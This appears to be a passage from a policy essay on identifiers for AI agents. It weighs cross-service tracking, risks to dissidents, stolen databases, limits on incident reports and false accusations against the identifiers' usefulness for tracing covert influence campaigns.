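The new legislation lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, order certain companies to keep data it needs to check their compliance with the Act. These include companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. However, the office may use information it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act, which seems to rule out passing it to police investigating a fraud.

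### Tracking people across services

The strongest objections to linking concern people who have no part in a campaign. An identifier can show that the same instance has visited several services, though it doesn't reveal the user's name by itself. Chan and colleagues compare this to the cookies that track people across websites. If an assistant presents the same ID to a bookshop, a clinic and a political forum, these services can combine their records and learn a great deal about its user, especially if the assistant runs for months.

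Chan and colleagues also warn that advertisers and political actors could use IDs to influence particular instances, and through them their users. For example, an influence campaign could use the IDs to recognise a voter's assistant on several sites and show it text designed to affect its advice.

A deployer can make this kind of tracking harder by giving each service a different opaque code. Its software could compute the code as

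code = Hash(secret key, root identifier, name of service)

The bookshop and the clinic would receive unrelated codes for the same assistant. All 1,000 writers in a campaign would still present the same code to any one platform, so the platform could search for that code as it would for a root identifier. But two platforms could no longer match their posts by comparing codes, so an investigator would need help from the root's deployer. The deployer would also have to supply the codes for any writers at other companies.

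The remaining details can weaken this protection. A deployer that starts a million instances a day starts about 12 every second. If an ID included the exact time of creation, as Chan and colleagues have suggested, two services could narrow their match to about a dozen instances, and the user's language or country might then identify the right one. Removing the time from the visible part of the ID would prevent this, but a platform could then no longer notice that a thousand of its new visitors had started within a few minutes of each other.

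### Dissidents and stolen databases

A government could use the same records to find its critics. Suppose a dissident uses an assistant to write to a thousand readers under several pen names. The records would look much like those of an influence campaign, with one root instance and many instances writing under invented identities. An official with one of the messages could trace it to the dissident's account and find the others. The logs could also expose every reader who replied.

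Chan and colleagues propose selective disclosure, in which different parties see different parts of an ID. A telephone company might see the deployer's name and an opaque code, while only government authorities could see the user's identity. This would protect users from curious companies but offer little protection against an overreaching government, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge could force a deployer to reveal its users. They also note that anyone who obtains a user's identity can pass it on.

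A deployer could add further barriers, such as storing the names with an intermediary in another country that releases them only after a court there agrees. This might protect the dissident, but it would slow a legitimate investigation while the logs were expiring. Another option would be to require IDs from the agents of businesses and governments but not from people's personal assistants, but operators of covert campaigns could then pose as private individuals.

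Someone could also steal the database that connects instances to accounts. Keeping records for less time limits the damage. If use is steady, a thief who copied 30 days of records would get about a twelfth of a year's worth. But deleting records after 30 days also protects an operator whose campaign goes unnoticed for that long.

A reasonable compromise would be to delete conversations quickly and keep the parent links for longer. Stolen links would reveal far less than stolen conversations, particularly if the deployer stored the account names separately. An investigator could group the instances of an old campaign and perhaps identify the account behind them, but without the prompts would struggle to prove what the user had asked for or to rule out a hijacking. The links would remain dangerous for the dissident, because one message could still lead to all the others.

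### Pressure to attach more information

Once IDs exist, services will probably want them to contain more information. Chan and colleagues expect that if certain patterns of activity accompany abuse, companies will want to collect data on those patterns. That data could make users easier to identify. Even an incident report without a name can identify a user if it describes what an instance did and when.

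Companies could also use the additional data to rank people. A service might refuse agents whose users resembled earlier fraudsters, even if the resemblance had nothing to do with fraud. Chan and colleagues compare this to software for detecting toxic language, which can be biased against African American English. People might not be able to avoid such rankings by refusing an ID for their agents. If most agents deal only with agents that have one, refusing could shut a person out of many ordinary services.

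Selective disclosure is more useful here than against a hostile government. A platform may need to know only that a recognised deployer is responsible for an agent and that nobody has reported the agent's ID as stolen. The deployer can keep the prompts and the user's history in its own files. The platform would then have less evidence of whether two suspicious accounts were connected, and investigators might need a warrant to read an instruction that would have exposed the campaign immediately.

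Incident reports need similar limits. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company should log from the smaller part it should disclose. They warn that someone might attack a system just to force its owner to publish confidential information in the report. For standard reports, they suggest replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains many incidents. This would protect the people involved, but an agent that posed as a nurse might be recorded only as "political messaging", and another company could not recognise the same campaign from that description.

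### False accusations

Suppose a thief takes over a student's account and uses its ID for 300 scam calls. The telephone company's records would link the calls to the student. Co-signatures would not protect the student, since the deployers would be signing records of real activity.

If the police followed Chan and colleagues' advice not to treat an ID as conclusive, they would also check where the thief logged in, who received the money, and whether the calls fit the student's other activity. This would prevent some injustices but leave some real cases unsolved, because there might be no second piece of evidence when a campaign ran under a zero-retention contract or on the operator's own machines.

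The student may also need records that privacy rules require the deployer to delete. If the thief only copied the ID onto another agent, the deployer's logs could show that the student's own instance made no calls. But if the accusation comes after 45 days and the deployer keeps logs for only 30, those logs will already have been deleted.
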